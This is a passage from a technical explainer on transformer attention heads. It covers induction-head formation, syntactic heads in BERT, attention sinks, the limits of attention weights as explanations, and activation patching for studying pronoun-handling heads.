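new k_j = s · k_j + (1 − s) · k_{j−1}

Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. In "Marie Curie won the prize. Marie", the key at "Curie" contains some of the key of the first "Marie", so a single head at the second "Marie" can find "Curie". With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and models with two or more layers acquired it earlier.

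This is good evidence that what had been missing was access to the previous token. It is slightly weaker evidence about induction heads, because the new keys would also help any other mechanism that uses the previous token. For small models, Olsson and colleagues could resolve much of this doubt by removing the heads.

They had no such ablations for their large models. They also trained each model only once and had only about 15 snapshots of each large one, which makes it less surprising that two changes fall in the same interval. They suggest that models may learn at this point to combine heads from different layers in general. Induction heads would then be one result of the change, and in large models other combinations might account for more of the improvement. A constant gap of 0.4 nats also doesn't mean that the mechanism stays the same, since the loss at both tokens keeps falling.

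The timing, at least, is similar in other models. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found that induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens of training in most of the Pythia models they studied, which range from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

Induction heads may well cause the jump in in-context learning that Olsson and colleagues measured, but that jump isn't the same as learning a task from examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, by Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt, tests whether models can pick up a task from ten examples in the prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the strongest function-vector heads lowered accuracy no more than removing random heads did. On Olsson and colleagues' measure of in-context learning, induction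 heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models.

### What an induction head needs before it can form

Induction heads appear suddenly, even though each training step changes the weights only slightly. To find out why, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied a two-layer attention-only model on an artificial task. Each sequence contains two images of characters, each followed by a label, and then a repeat of one of the images. The model has to give that image's label. Since the labels change at random from one sequence to the next, the model can't memorise them and has to find the right one earlier in the sequence.

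Accuracy first stayed at 50% because the model had learned to choose one of the two labels in the sequence but not to tell which one was right. It then rose quickly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

To find out what caused the delay, Singh and colleagues trained the model again while *clamping* parts of the circuit, which means fixing their activity from the start of training at what a finished circuit would produce. They watched how the model learned the rest.

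| Part supplied from the start | Left to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Long plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | All the rest | Much the same |
| Whole previous-token head | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | Previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
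| Previous-token head and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth curve |
| Previous-token head and matching | Copying | Smooth curve |

They concluded that three parts have to develop together: the previous-token head, the matching of queries to keys in the induction head, and the copying of the label to the output. Researchers had usually assumed that copying was easy and focused on the other two.

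A product of three numbers behaves in much the same way. In this example, the circuit's strength is a × b × c, the target is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². If all three numbers start at 0.1, the gradient for a is about 0.01 in size. If b and c are already 1, it is 0.9, or 90 times as large. Changing one number therefore barely reduces the loss while the other two are small, and progress is slow. As all three grow, each one increases the gradients of the others and the loss drops quickly, so the change can look sudden even when the parts develop smoothly.

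The three-part account also explains changes in timing. When Singh and colleagues used more kinds of image, matching took longer to learn but copying didn't. With more labels, copying took longer instead. Both changes delayed the drop in loss.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces a minimal model of this kind to 19 numbers. Only three of them became large during training, and those three together make up an induction head. When training could change only those three, the head formed slightly sooner. Neither study shows that the same parts cause the delay in a large language model, where a previous-token head is useful for many things besides induction.

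Singh and colleagues' model also formed more induction heads than it needed. All eight heads in its second layer behaved somewhat like induction heads. The model scored about 98% with only the strongest of them active, and about the same with only the other seven. Each head could also learn the task as the only second-layer head active throughout training, though more slowly. The head that learned fastest alone became the strongest in the full model. Singh and colleagues suggest that the heads may be "racing to minimize the loss", with the winner depending on the starting weights.

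So the extra heads speed up learning even though the finished model hardly needs them. This fits the two-head toy calculation, in which the weaker head keeps its share, better than it fits the idea that training gives each head its own job.

### Syntactic heads in BERT

BERT's syntactic heads also form quickly. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT from scratch and tracked how well its attention weights matched a grammatical parse. To score the match, they took the best-matching heads and counted how many words those heads linked to the word each depends on. In all three training runs, the score rose sharply in a brief window while the loss fell steeply.

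Chen and colleagues found that the model's scores on a grammar test began to climb just after the syntactic attention had formed, while the loss was still falling. The test, BLiMP, consists of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is acceptable, for example because only its verb agrees with its subject. The model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

An earlier event need not cause a later one, so Chen and colleagues manipulated the attention during training by adding a term to the loss:

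loss = ordinary loss + λ Σ γ(x_i, x_j)

The sum is over pairs of grammatically linked words, and γ is the largest attention weight between the words in a pair. A positive λ penalises attention between such words, and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives averages over three runs after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tests.

| Attention between linked words | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
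|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Models with suppressed syntactic attention have worse grammar, but Chen and colleagues' conclusion that such attention is necessary for grammatical ability seems too strong. Guessing would score 50% on BLiMP. The ordinary models scored 24 percentage points above that, and the suppressed models still scored 17 points above it. Chen and colleagues accept that the model eventually learns other ways to handle some of the grammar.

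The penalty affects more than syntactic heads. Because many grammatically linked words are next to each other, it also discourages heads from attending to the previous or next token, which may cause some of the damage.

Promoting syntactic attention did not improve grammar and did a lot of harm elsewhere. Briefly suppressing it lowered the loss slightly, though the advantage faded with longer training. Chen and colleagues think that syntactic attention competes with another strategy, which began to lower the loss at about 6,000 steps when they suppressed syntactic attention. When they continued the suppression well beyond that point, the sudden rise in syntactic attention never occurred. Ending the suppression while the model was still learning the other strategy produced the worst models. The functions that heads acquire can therefore depend on what the model has already learned, as well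 as on which functions are useful.

### Measuring how heads diverge

The studies above look for functions that researchers had already defined. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) tried to detect heads becoming different from one another without first deciding what they do. Their measure describes how freely a head's weights can change before the model gets worse.

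Take all the small changes to one head's weights that raise the loss by less than some amount t, and let V(t) be the volume they fill in the space of possible weights. The coefficient λ (unrelated to the λ in the penalty above) describes how fast this volume shrinks as the limit tightens. For very small t,

V(t/2) / V(t) = 2^(−λ)

If a head had a single weight and the loss rose with the square of any change to it, halving t would divide the volume by √2, so λ would be ½. With ten such weights, halving t would divide the volume by 32, and λ would be 5. Weights that don't affect the loss add nothing to λ. A higher λ therefore means that training has constrained the head more, so a head with a low λ can be described more simply. Real heads have far too many weights for an exact calculation, so Wang and colleagues estimate λ by making many small random changes to the weights and averaging the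 rise in loss.

They applied this to a two-layer attention-only model. The heads' curves were similar early in training and then separated. Automatic clustering of the curves grouped the heads by type, matching the types that Wang and colleagues had identified separately: previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads and *multigram heads*. Multigram heads help to predict common combinations of tokens, including ones with gaps, such as an opening bracket and its closing bracket. In the second layer, the induction heads ended with low values, as one would expect of a simple rule, and the multigram heads that had memorised more combinations ended with higher ones.

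Measuring the loss on only one kind of text can reveal finer differences between heads. The model's two induction heads had almost the same value on general text, but one had a much higher value on computer code. Ablation supported this difference. The predictions that worsened most when that head was removed tended to involve punctuation and special characters. Those that worsened most without the other head had less to do with code-like structure.

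The theory behind the estimates assumes that the model is at a local minimum of the loss, where no small change to the weights would improve it, but this is unlikely in the middle of training. Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of the heads more than the numbers. The coefficient also can't identify a head's function, since two heads with equal values may do different things.

### Heads that change function

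Some heads in the same model changed function during training. At step 8,500, one first-layer multigram head mattered for one set of token combinations. By the end of training, removing it mainly harmed the prediction of closing brackets, a task that a second-layer head also performed. Wang and colleagues found that the second-layer head had come to rely on first-layer multigram heads for nested brackets. Heads that ended as previous-token or induction heads had also helped with simple token combinations earlier.

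Yin and Steinhardt report a larger change in the Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads, which carry a representation of the task in the prompt, around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which then fell as their function-vector scores rose. They saw no head change in the opposite direction, but heads had less opportunity to, because function-vector heads appeared so much later.

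Yin and Steinhardt favour the explanation that induction helps a head develop the more effective function-vector mechanism, after which the head stops performing induction. But some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, and no one has checked whether removing induction heads during training would stop function-vector heads from forming. Yin and Steinhardt also consider that these heads may keep performing both functions, and that their induction scores fall because their attention has to serve several purposes. They think this is less likely, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still does considerable damage.

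In trained models, the two functions only partly overlap. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) examined the heads with the largest effects in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On prompts with examples, these heads mostly attended to the example answers, as induction heads might. On repeated random tokens, only some of them behaved like induction heads.

One head can also take over another's function while the model's performance stays the same. Tigges and colleagues searched for circuits in Pythia models at up to 154 points in training. In one task, the model had to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The heads that copy the right name to the output appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, as the models learned the task or just before. Later in training, some heads in the circuit weakened, strengthened or stopped performing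 their function, and others took over. According to Tigges and colleagues, the circuit's overall method stayed the same.

Tigges and colleagues found that the combined successor score of the models' successor heads declined with further training, but the models didn't get worse at a task that depends on those heads, completing a range of years such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. They suggest that fewer heads may have been performing the task, each with a larger effect. A description of a head may therefore be out of date after further training, even if the model's behavior hasn't changed.

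None of these studies follows a coreference head through training. Tigges and colleagues come closest with another task, in which a model should continue "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with "he" rather than "she". Models with more than 70 million parameters learned it at about the same rate. Attention heads play only a small part in the circuit, which feed-forward networks dominate. At least one head must still carry information from "Paul" to the end of the sentence, because attention is the only route between tokens. But the example mentions only one person, so a model can answer from the gender of the name without choosing between antecedents. The task therefore doesn't show when a head that makes such a choice would form, or whether it would form suddenly.

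### Different starting weights and different architectures

Researchers can repeat a training run with a different random *seed*, the number that determines the starting weights. A function that depends mainly on the data and the architecture should appear again, though perhaps in a different head. Webster and colleagues found that the best coreference heads differed between trained models, which fits this pattern.

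In Chen and colleagues' three runs, syntactic attention formed at about the same time, but afterwards it was more stable in some runs than in others. Their score uses whichever heads match the grammar best, so it doesn't show whether the same heads were involved each time. They also found no correlation across seeds between the amount of syntactic attention and the model's language abilities, which is another reason to be careful about treating syntactic heads as the source of grammatical skill.

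Some architectures aim to make heads more distinct. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) divides the residual stream into one part that only attention updates and another that only feed-forward networks update. It also restricts how heads can mix their information. In models with fewer than 30 million parameters, the recommended version raises the loss by 2.5% compared with unrestricted mixing.

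To measure specialisation, Kerce and Fox average each head's attention pattern over many texts and compare the averages. If a_i and a_j are the average patterns of two heads, their score for the pair is

1 − (a_i · a_j) / (‖a_i‖ ‖a_j‖)

which is 0 when the patterns have the same shape and 1 when they don't overlap at all. The average over all pairs rose from 0.42 with four heads to 0.85 with sixteen, while the total width of the model stayed the same. The loss fell slightly, from 2.86 to 2.80.

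Heads in these models attend to more varied places when there are more heads. But the comparison changes only the number of heads, so it can't show that the new architecture is responsible, and an ordinary transformer might show the same rise. The score also measures differences in attention, not in function. One head that always attends to the previous token and another that always attends to the token before that would score a perfect 1, although both are simple positional heads. Averaging is a particular problem for anaphora because antecedents occur at different distances in different texts. Two heads that resolve different kinds of pronouns could therefore have nearly the same average pattern and count as unspecialised.

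## Why attention weights can misstate what a head contributes

A high attention weight does not establish that a head uses the word it attends to. Suppose a head attends from "its" to "Law" with a weight of 0.9. The vector that the head copies from the position of "Law" may be tiny or carry little information about that word, or quite different weights may give the same output. The attention pattern would not reveal any of these problems. Yet most claims about pronoun heads rely at some point on the inference that a head with such a weight uses "Law" to process "its".

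### The length of the copied vector

A head multiplies each vector it copies by an attention weight, so the weight alone doesn't determine the size of the result. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 3 contributes 0.3, more than three times as much. (The length, or *norm*, of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.)

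Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector instead. In the earlier notation, and leaving out a constant that some models add, this is

‖A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j‖

They applied the measure to BERT on Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues had used. The vectors' lengths before weighting varied enough to matter. In an average head, their standard deviation was 22% of the mean, and in the most variable head the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest.

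The biggest change was for special tokens, which are the marker at the start of BERT's input and the separator after each passage. These tokens and punctuation marks receive very large attention weights, but they contributed little on the new measure. For separators, the weight and the length of the vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely cancelled out. The correlation was −0.34 for the opening marker, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. Large weights on ordinary words therefore don't systematically go with short vectors, which is reassuring for research on grammar and coreference.

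BERT's heads also copy shorter vectors from common words. A word's frequency rank correlated at 0.75 with the length of its vector (rarer words had longer ones) but at only 0.06 with its attention weight. This could matter for coreference scores that count an earlier "he" as an antecedent of a later one. Because "he" is very common, a link to it may well contribute less than a link of the same weight to a name.

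In a German-to-English translation system, Kobayashi and colleagues matched source words with their translations more accurately using the lengths than using the weights. In one of their examples, the decoder has written "a" and is about to write "student". The earlier layers concentrate on "ein" and the later ones on "Schüler", so a layer can seem to attend to the wrong word when it is processing the word just written.

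The length of a vector shows how much a head copies, but not what it copies or whether the model uses it. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions also cancel when the head adds them.

### Attention sinks

The separators are an example of an *attention sink*, a token that receives a lot of attention while contributing little information. In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, more than half of all attention goes to separators. If attention were spread evenly, the two separators in a 128-token passage would get about 1/64 of it.

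Separators seem to give a head somewhere to attend when its function doesn't apply. In the object head 8-10, for example, words that aren't nouns mostly attend to a separator. Clark and colleagues also considered whether separators collect information about the whole passage for other heads to use, but over 90% of the separators' attention goes to themselves and each other rather than broadly to the passage. They then calculated how much a small change in each attention weight would affect BERT's loss. From layer 5 onwards, changing the attention to separators made very little difference. The short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found explain how a head can give a token most of its attention and still add almost nothing.

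In decoders, the sink is usually the first token. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that in GPT-2 Medium the first token gets 52% of all attention, and that it gets the most attention in 76% of cases, counting each head at each position. Larger models show the same pattern. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement of 46.7% in a model with 15 billion parameters, rising to 83% in one layer.

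The first token is a convenient sink because every later token can attend to it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that it also never receives information from other tokens, so its vector doesn't depend on the rest of the text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the first attention layer marks this token by moving its vector into a separate region from those of later tokens. If a text repeats one word many times, the repeated tokens become sinks too. This makes sense because a weighted average of identical value vectors is that same vector. Attention therefore gives each copy the same result as the first token, which can attend only to itself.

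According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), the first token's key and value vectors are both unusually short. The key can still get a high score because it points in nearly the same direction as the queries, and a dot product depends on angle as well as length. The short value then keeps the token's contribution to the head's output small, even when its attention weight is high.

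A sink can strongly affect the output even if it adds almost nothing to it directly. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.90 to the first token, 0.06 to "museum" and 0.04 to the other tokens combined. If the first token is deleted, the remaining weights must still sum to 1, so the weight on "museum" rises to 0.60 and the head adds ten times as much of that word's vector. This may be why models that process long streams of text break down when the software discards the first few tokens to save memory.

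On this view, the sink works as a volume control. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that it protects a model from over-mixing, in which repeated rounds of attention blend the tokens' vectors too much. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) tests a related idea by giving models an explicit volume control, known as *gated attention*. In a simple version, which *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) also uses, the head calculates its attention weights as usual, and the model then multiplies the head's output by

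g_i = σ(w · x_i)

where x_i is the vector at the current position, w is a list of learned numbers, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Sinks disappeared in models with such gates. They remained when the gate was a fixed number, or depended only on the token or its position. A head apparently needs to adjust its volume to the context, and uses a sink if it has no other way to do so.

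*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that gates remove sinks, in models with 1 billion and 15 billion parameters. Other remedies have had mixed results:

- *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes adding a learned sink that is separate from the text. It absorbed most of the unwanted attention in some heads, but in others the first token remained the main sink, so the developers left it out of their final design.
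- *One Token Is Enough* (2026) studies diffusion language models, in which the sink moves around and often falls on blanks or masked words. Adding a dedicated sink token improved their performance.
- *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) proposes a method for models that are already trained, and reports better test scores from it than from adding gates during fine-tuning.

Sinks may not always be empty. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process both images and text, cites a recent analysis arguing that the sink holds structured information about the whole input and influences the output.

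A head that attends mostly to a sink may therefore still copy mainly from the antecedent. Gates can cause the opposite problem. A head could give the antecedent a weight of 0.90 while its gate is at 0.01, so it would look like an excellent pronoun head judging by its attention weights but would add almost nothing.

### Positions that hold information from several words

Even if the copied vector is long, it may not be mainly about the word at that position, since earlier layers add information from other words. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured the mixing in BERT by calculating how sensitive each position's vector is to each input word. The share of word i in the vector e_j at position j is

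‖∂e_j/∂x_i‖ / Σ_k ‖∂e_j/∂x_k‖

where ∂e_j/∂x_i describes how e_j changes when the input vector of word i changes slightly.

The median share of a position's own word was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth, and 10.7% after the twelfth. The test sentences averaged 58 tokens, so an even split would give each token about 2%. A position's own word usually still had the largest share, but another word had a larger one at 18% of positions by the sixth layer and at 30% in the last two layers. Most of the added information came from nearby words.

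BERT's coreference head 5-4 takes its input from the fourth layer, where a typical word contributes between 14.4% and 30.6% of the vector at its own position. The heads in the 2017 pictures belong to another model, whose shares can't be inferred from BERT's, but the vector at "Law" had also been through four layers of mixing. The line from "its" to "Law" shows which position the head attends to, and the head could be copying information that an earlier layer moved there from "perfect".

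Brunner and colleagues also found that the original word can usually be recovered from its vector. They trained a linear map to convert each vector back to its input word, and looked for the closest match among the words in the sentence. Even in the last layer, this identified 93% of the tokens. A vector can therefore be sensitive to dozens of words and still contain enough information to identify the original one. We can reasonably assume that information about "Law" is available at its position, but whether a head copies that information depends on the head's OV circuit.

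### Different weights with the same output

Brunner and colleagues also prove that in long texts a head's attention weights generally aren't *identifiable*, meaning that more than one set of weights could have produced the head's output.

The museum example shows why. Its four value vectors were (2, 0) for "museum", (0, 1) for "its", (1, 1) for "lost" and (1, 0) for "The", and the output was (1.72, 0.15). A second set of weights gives exactly the same output:

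| | museum | its | lost | The |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Alternative weights | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

Subtracting 0.10 from each of the weights on "museum" and "its", and adding 0.10 to each of the weights on "lost" and "The", leaves the head's output unchanged, because (2, 0) + (0, 1) equals (1, 1) + (1, 0). The four weights have to satisfy only three conditions, one for each of the output's two entries and one requiring the weights to sum to 1, so one degree of freedom is left. In general, n tokens with value vectors of d entries leave at least n − d − 1 degrees of freedom. Value vectors in a BERT head have 64 entries, so a passage of 128 tokens leaves at least 63.

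The alternative weights are more limited than this might suggest, because no weight can be negative. In the example, the weight on "museum" can range only from 0.72 to 0.85, so "museum" gets by far the most weight in every possible set. The weights can vary much more when words have similar value vectors. If a head copies only grammatical gender, and two nouns have the same gender, the head can move all of its attention from one to the other without changing its output.

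To remove the ambiguity, Brunner and colleagues proposed *effective attention*, which subtracts the part of the weights that has no influence on the output. In BERT, it is identical to ordinary attention for passages of fewer than 64 tokens and diverges from it as passages get longer. With effective attention, the peak of attention to separators in the middle layers disappears, which again suggests that this attention has no effect on the output.

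Effective attention is hard to interpret, though. In the museum example, the effective weights are about 0.60 for "museum", −0.07 for "its", 0.22 for "lost" and 0.30 for "The". One weight is negative, and "The" ranks second instead of last. These are the smallest weights that produce the right output, but there is no reason to think they describe what the head attends to any better than the original weights do.

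*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) argues that the proof considers only the second half of the calculation. A head's weights can't take arbitrary values, because they are computed from queries and keys. With this constraint included, the paper finds that identifiability depends heavily on the size of the key vectors, and suggests making them smaller.

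A more basic reply is also available: researchers don't need to infer the weights from the output, because the software records them. For the given model and text, the head did give "museum" a weight of 0.83. The proof does show that later layers receive only the output, which is the same for both rows of the table. A difference between two attention patterns may therefore have no effect on the model.

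### Tracing attention back to the words

If vectors in later layers are mixtures, one remedy is to trace the mixing back to the input. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, propose two ways of doing this from attention weights alone. Both first allow for the residual stream, which carries each token's vector forward unchanged, by averaging the table of attention weights with a table in which every token attends only to itself:

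A = 0.5 × attention + 0.5 × identity

*Attention rollout* multiplies the adjusted weights along each path from a later position back to an input word, then adds up the products. *Attention flow* treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates the maximum flow between the same two points. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe.

Suppose that in the first layer "lost" assigns a weight of 0.9 to "museum" and 0.1 to itself, while "its" attends only to itself. In the second layer, "its" assigns 0.8 to "lost" and 0.2 to itself. The adjusted weights are 0.45 from "lost" to "museum" and 0.40 from "its" to "lost". Rollout multiplies them to get 0.18, and flow takes the smaller, 0.40.

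| Word | Second-layer weight from "its" | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| museum | 0 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| lost | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| its | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Both methods pick up the indirect link to "museum", which the second layer's own weights don't show. The flow values add up to more than 1 because the method calculates each word's value separately, so the capacity of one connection can count towards two words.

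Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on a six-layer encoder trained to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural, as after "the key to the cabinets". To measure a word's importance, they replaced the word with an unknown-word marker and recorded the change in the prediction. The raw weights in the last layer had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with importance, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. They also tested a smaller version of BERT on a sentiment task, using gradients to measure importance. There, the correlations were only 0.09 for the raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

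"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" also tested pronouns. It hid the pronoun in "The author talked to Sara about … book" and compared BERT's preference for "his" or "her" with the attention to "author" and "Sara". Attention rollout and attention flow matched BERT's preference, but the raw weights in the last layer didn't. In "Mary convinced John of … love", only attention flow matched. Two sentences are very little evidence, and an author can be a woman, so "her" in the first sentence doesn't have to mean Sara.

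Both methods have the same problems as the attention weights they start from. They ignore vector lengths and the feed-forward networks, and they assume that attention and the residual stream always contribute equally. Abnar and Zuidema also averaged all the heads in a layer for these tests, although they describe how to treat heads separately. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) states that the "information flow" in rollout is a property of the method, and that the model's actual vectors may develop differently.

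In a decoder, the mask gives early tokens more chances to receive attention, and Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for this. Sinks must make the bias worse, since rollout counts attention to the first token as information even when the copied vector is close to zero. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a decoder and tested how well it found the relevant words in a question-answering dataset. Rollout's average precision was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for AtMan's own method, which alters attention and measures the effect on the output. Flow required too much computation to try.

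### The dispute over attention as explanation

A separate dispute began with models that were not transformers. Many text classifiers around 2019 used a *recurrent network*, which processes the words in order and updates a vector after each one. A single attention layer then took a weighted average of these vectors, and the classifier used it to make its prediction. Developers often highlighted the words with the largest weights as the reasons for the prediction.

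Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that treating attention weights as an explanation of a network's prediction was unjustified. If the weights explained the prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction. Neither was consistently true of the networks they tested, which processed the text in both directions.

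In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, one based on gradients and the other on leaving the word out. Attention's correlation with the gradient measure was about 0.37 for film reviews and only about 0.1 for telling hockey posts from baseball posts. They then shuffled the weights at random 100 times per text, and often found that the prediction barely changed. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but moved the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original attention emphasised "waste", but an alternative that emphasised "was" gave the same prediction. Moving the attention did sometimes change the result, as when a network had correctly found signs of diabetes in a medical record, probably because a few words carried most of the evidence.

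*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tests a weaker claim, that the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, whatever words those vectors represent. Serrano and Smith set weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. In their main recurrent models, removing the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, but in 84% to 90% of texts neither removal changed the decision. When they removed weights from largest to smallest, they often had to remove a large share before the decision changed. Compared with removing weights in order of size, removing them in order of gradient changed the decision sooner in at least 1.6 times as many texts as it did later.

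Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but objected to their search for alternative weights, because it chose new weights separately for each text without showing that any trained model would produce them. They also argued that a model can have more than one valid explanation, so finding a second one doesn't refute the first.

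In their first experiment, they set all the attention weights to be equal. This lowered the F1 score by less than one point on the two news datasets, so attention contributed very little there and those datasets couldn't settle the question. On the diabetes records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

They then trained a complete model to imitate the original's predictions while attending differently:

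loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention

On four datasets, the new models scored about as well as the originals, though their attention differed from the originals' by 0.41 to 0.51 on a scale with a maximum of 0.69. But for a given change in the predictions, their attention changed less than in Jain and Wallace's search.

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the original weights were still better in some sense by giving different sets of weights to a simple classifier that processes each word without its context. The table shows the classifier's F1 scores.

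| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights clearly contain useful information about which words matter. It is less clear whether the last row is evidence that the other model's weights describe that model poorly. If its recurrent network moves information to unusual positions, the model may need to attend to those positions to use it, even though the words there are useless to a classifier without access to the context.

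Much of the disagreement is about the word "explanation". Jain and Wallace mean a *faithful* explanation, one that identifies what produced the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter think attention may still provide a *plausible* one, a reasonable account that people find convincing, though they agree that their results should worry anyone looking for a single faithful account. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that researchers who want to find the most important input words should use methods designed for that purpose. A survey, *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), says the debate is unlikely to end soon.

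### From recurrent classifiers to transformer heads

Serrano and Smith warn that attention with several heads and attention between the words of one text may behave differently from the attention they tested. The formula is probably not the important difference, since Jain and Wallace got similar results with the scaled dot products that transformers use.

Much of the problem seems to come from mixing information between words, which transformers also do. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simple one that processes each word separately, the correlation for film reviews rose from about 0.37 to 0.65. Serrano and Smith also found that attention ranked importance about as well as gradients, or better, once they removed the network that mixes the words. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) trained recurrent networks to keep their vectors more distinct,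 and shuffling the weights then changed the output significantly. By the same reasoning, attention should be easiest to interpret in terms of words in a transformer's first layer, but heads that resolve pronouns tend to be in later layers.

A single head's weights probably explain a transformer's prediction even less well than the weights in these classifiers explained theirs. The recurrent classifier's decision depended entirely on one weighted average, whereas a transformer head makes only one of many contributions to the residual stream, so the model can often reach the same prediction without that head. Pruthi and colleagues, cited by Brunner and colleagues, trained self-attention models to produce misleading attention patterns with little loss of accuracy.

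However, most claims about attention heads are narrower than the claim that attention explains a prediction. "Head 5-4 attends from mentions to their antecedents" describes where the head attends, and it remains true even if the copied vectors are short or the prediction doesn't depend on them. The experiments with recurrent classifiers don't contradict such claims, but they count against inferring from attention patterns alone that a prediction depends on a head. That inference requires intervening on the head itself, for example by activation patching.

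## Causal tests of heads that handle pronouns and names

Researchers can intervene on a head in several ways, which differ mainly in what they put in place of its original output.

Suppose a head helps a model choose between "he" and "she". In the part of the residual stream that later layers use for this choice, the head writes 6 if the antecedent is a man and 4 if it is a woman. (The numbers are invented.) An experimenter who wants to interfere with the head in a sentence about a man has four options:

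- *Zero ablation* replaces the 6 with 0.
- *Mean ablation* replaces it with the head's average output over a reference set of texts, here 5.
- *Resampled ablation* replaces it with the head's output on a text picked at random, which is sometimes 4 and sometimes 6.
- *Activation patching* replaces it with the head's output on a matching sentence about a woman, which is 4.

Zero ablation is the simplest method, but it removes more than the gender information. Later layers have learned to work with a value of about 5, so a 0 may disturb them in ways unrelated to pronouns. Mean ablation removes only what varies between texts. But it sets the output to 5, a value the head never writes, which is a reason to prefer resampling or patching.

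### One patching run, step by step

A model should continue "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". To measure how much one head contributes to this, an experimenter runs the model three times:

1. Run the model on the Dave sentence and record the *logit difference*, which is the logit of "he" minus the logit of "she". Say it is 4.
2. Run the model on "So Jane is a really great friend, isn't" and store the output of every head at every position. Say the logit difference is now −4. Both sentences need the same number of tokens, so that the positions match.
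3. Run the model on the Dave sentence again, but replace the chosen head's output at the last position with its stored output from the Jane sentence. Later layers then compute as usual from the altered residual stream. Say the logit difference comes out at 1.

The patch moved the logit difference by 3 out of a possible 8, or 37.5% of the way from "he" to "she". The experimenter repeats the third step for every head and repeats the whole procedure for many pairs of names. Because only the name differs between the sentences, a head with a large effect must be passing on something that depends on the name.

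That head may affect the prediction directly, or it may act through later heads that read its output. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced *path patching* to separate these effects. The technique inserts the head's output from the Jane sentence but holds all the other heads at their outputs from the Dave sentence. The change can then reach a chosen destination only through the residual stream and the feed-forward networks. The destination can be the final prediction, or the query, key or value of a particular later head. If patching the direct path to the prediction lowers the logit difference only from 4 to 3.5, most of the head's effect goes through other heads.

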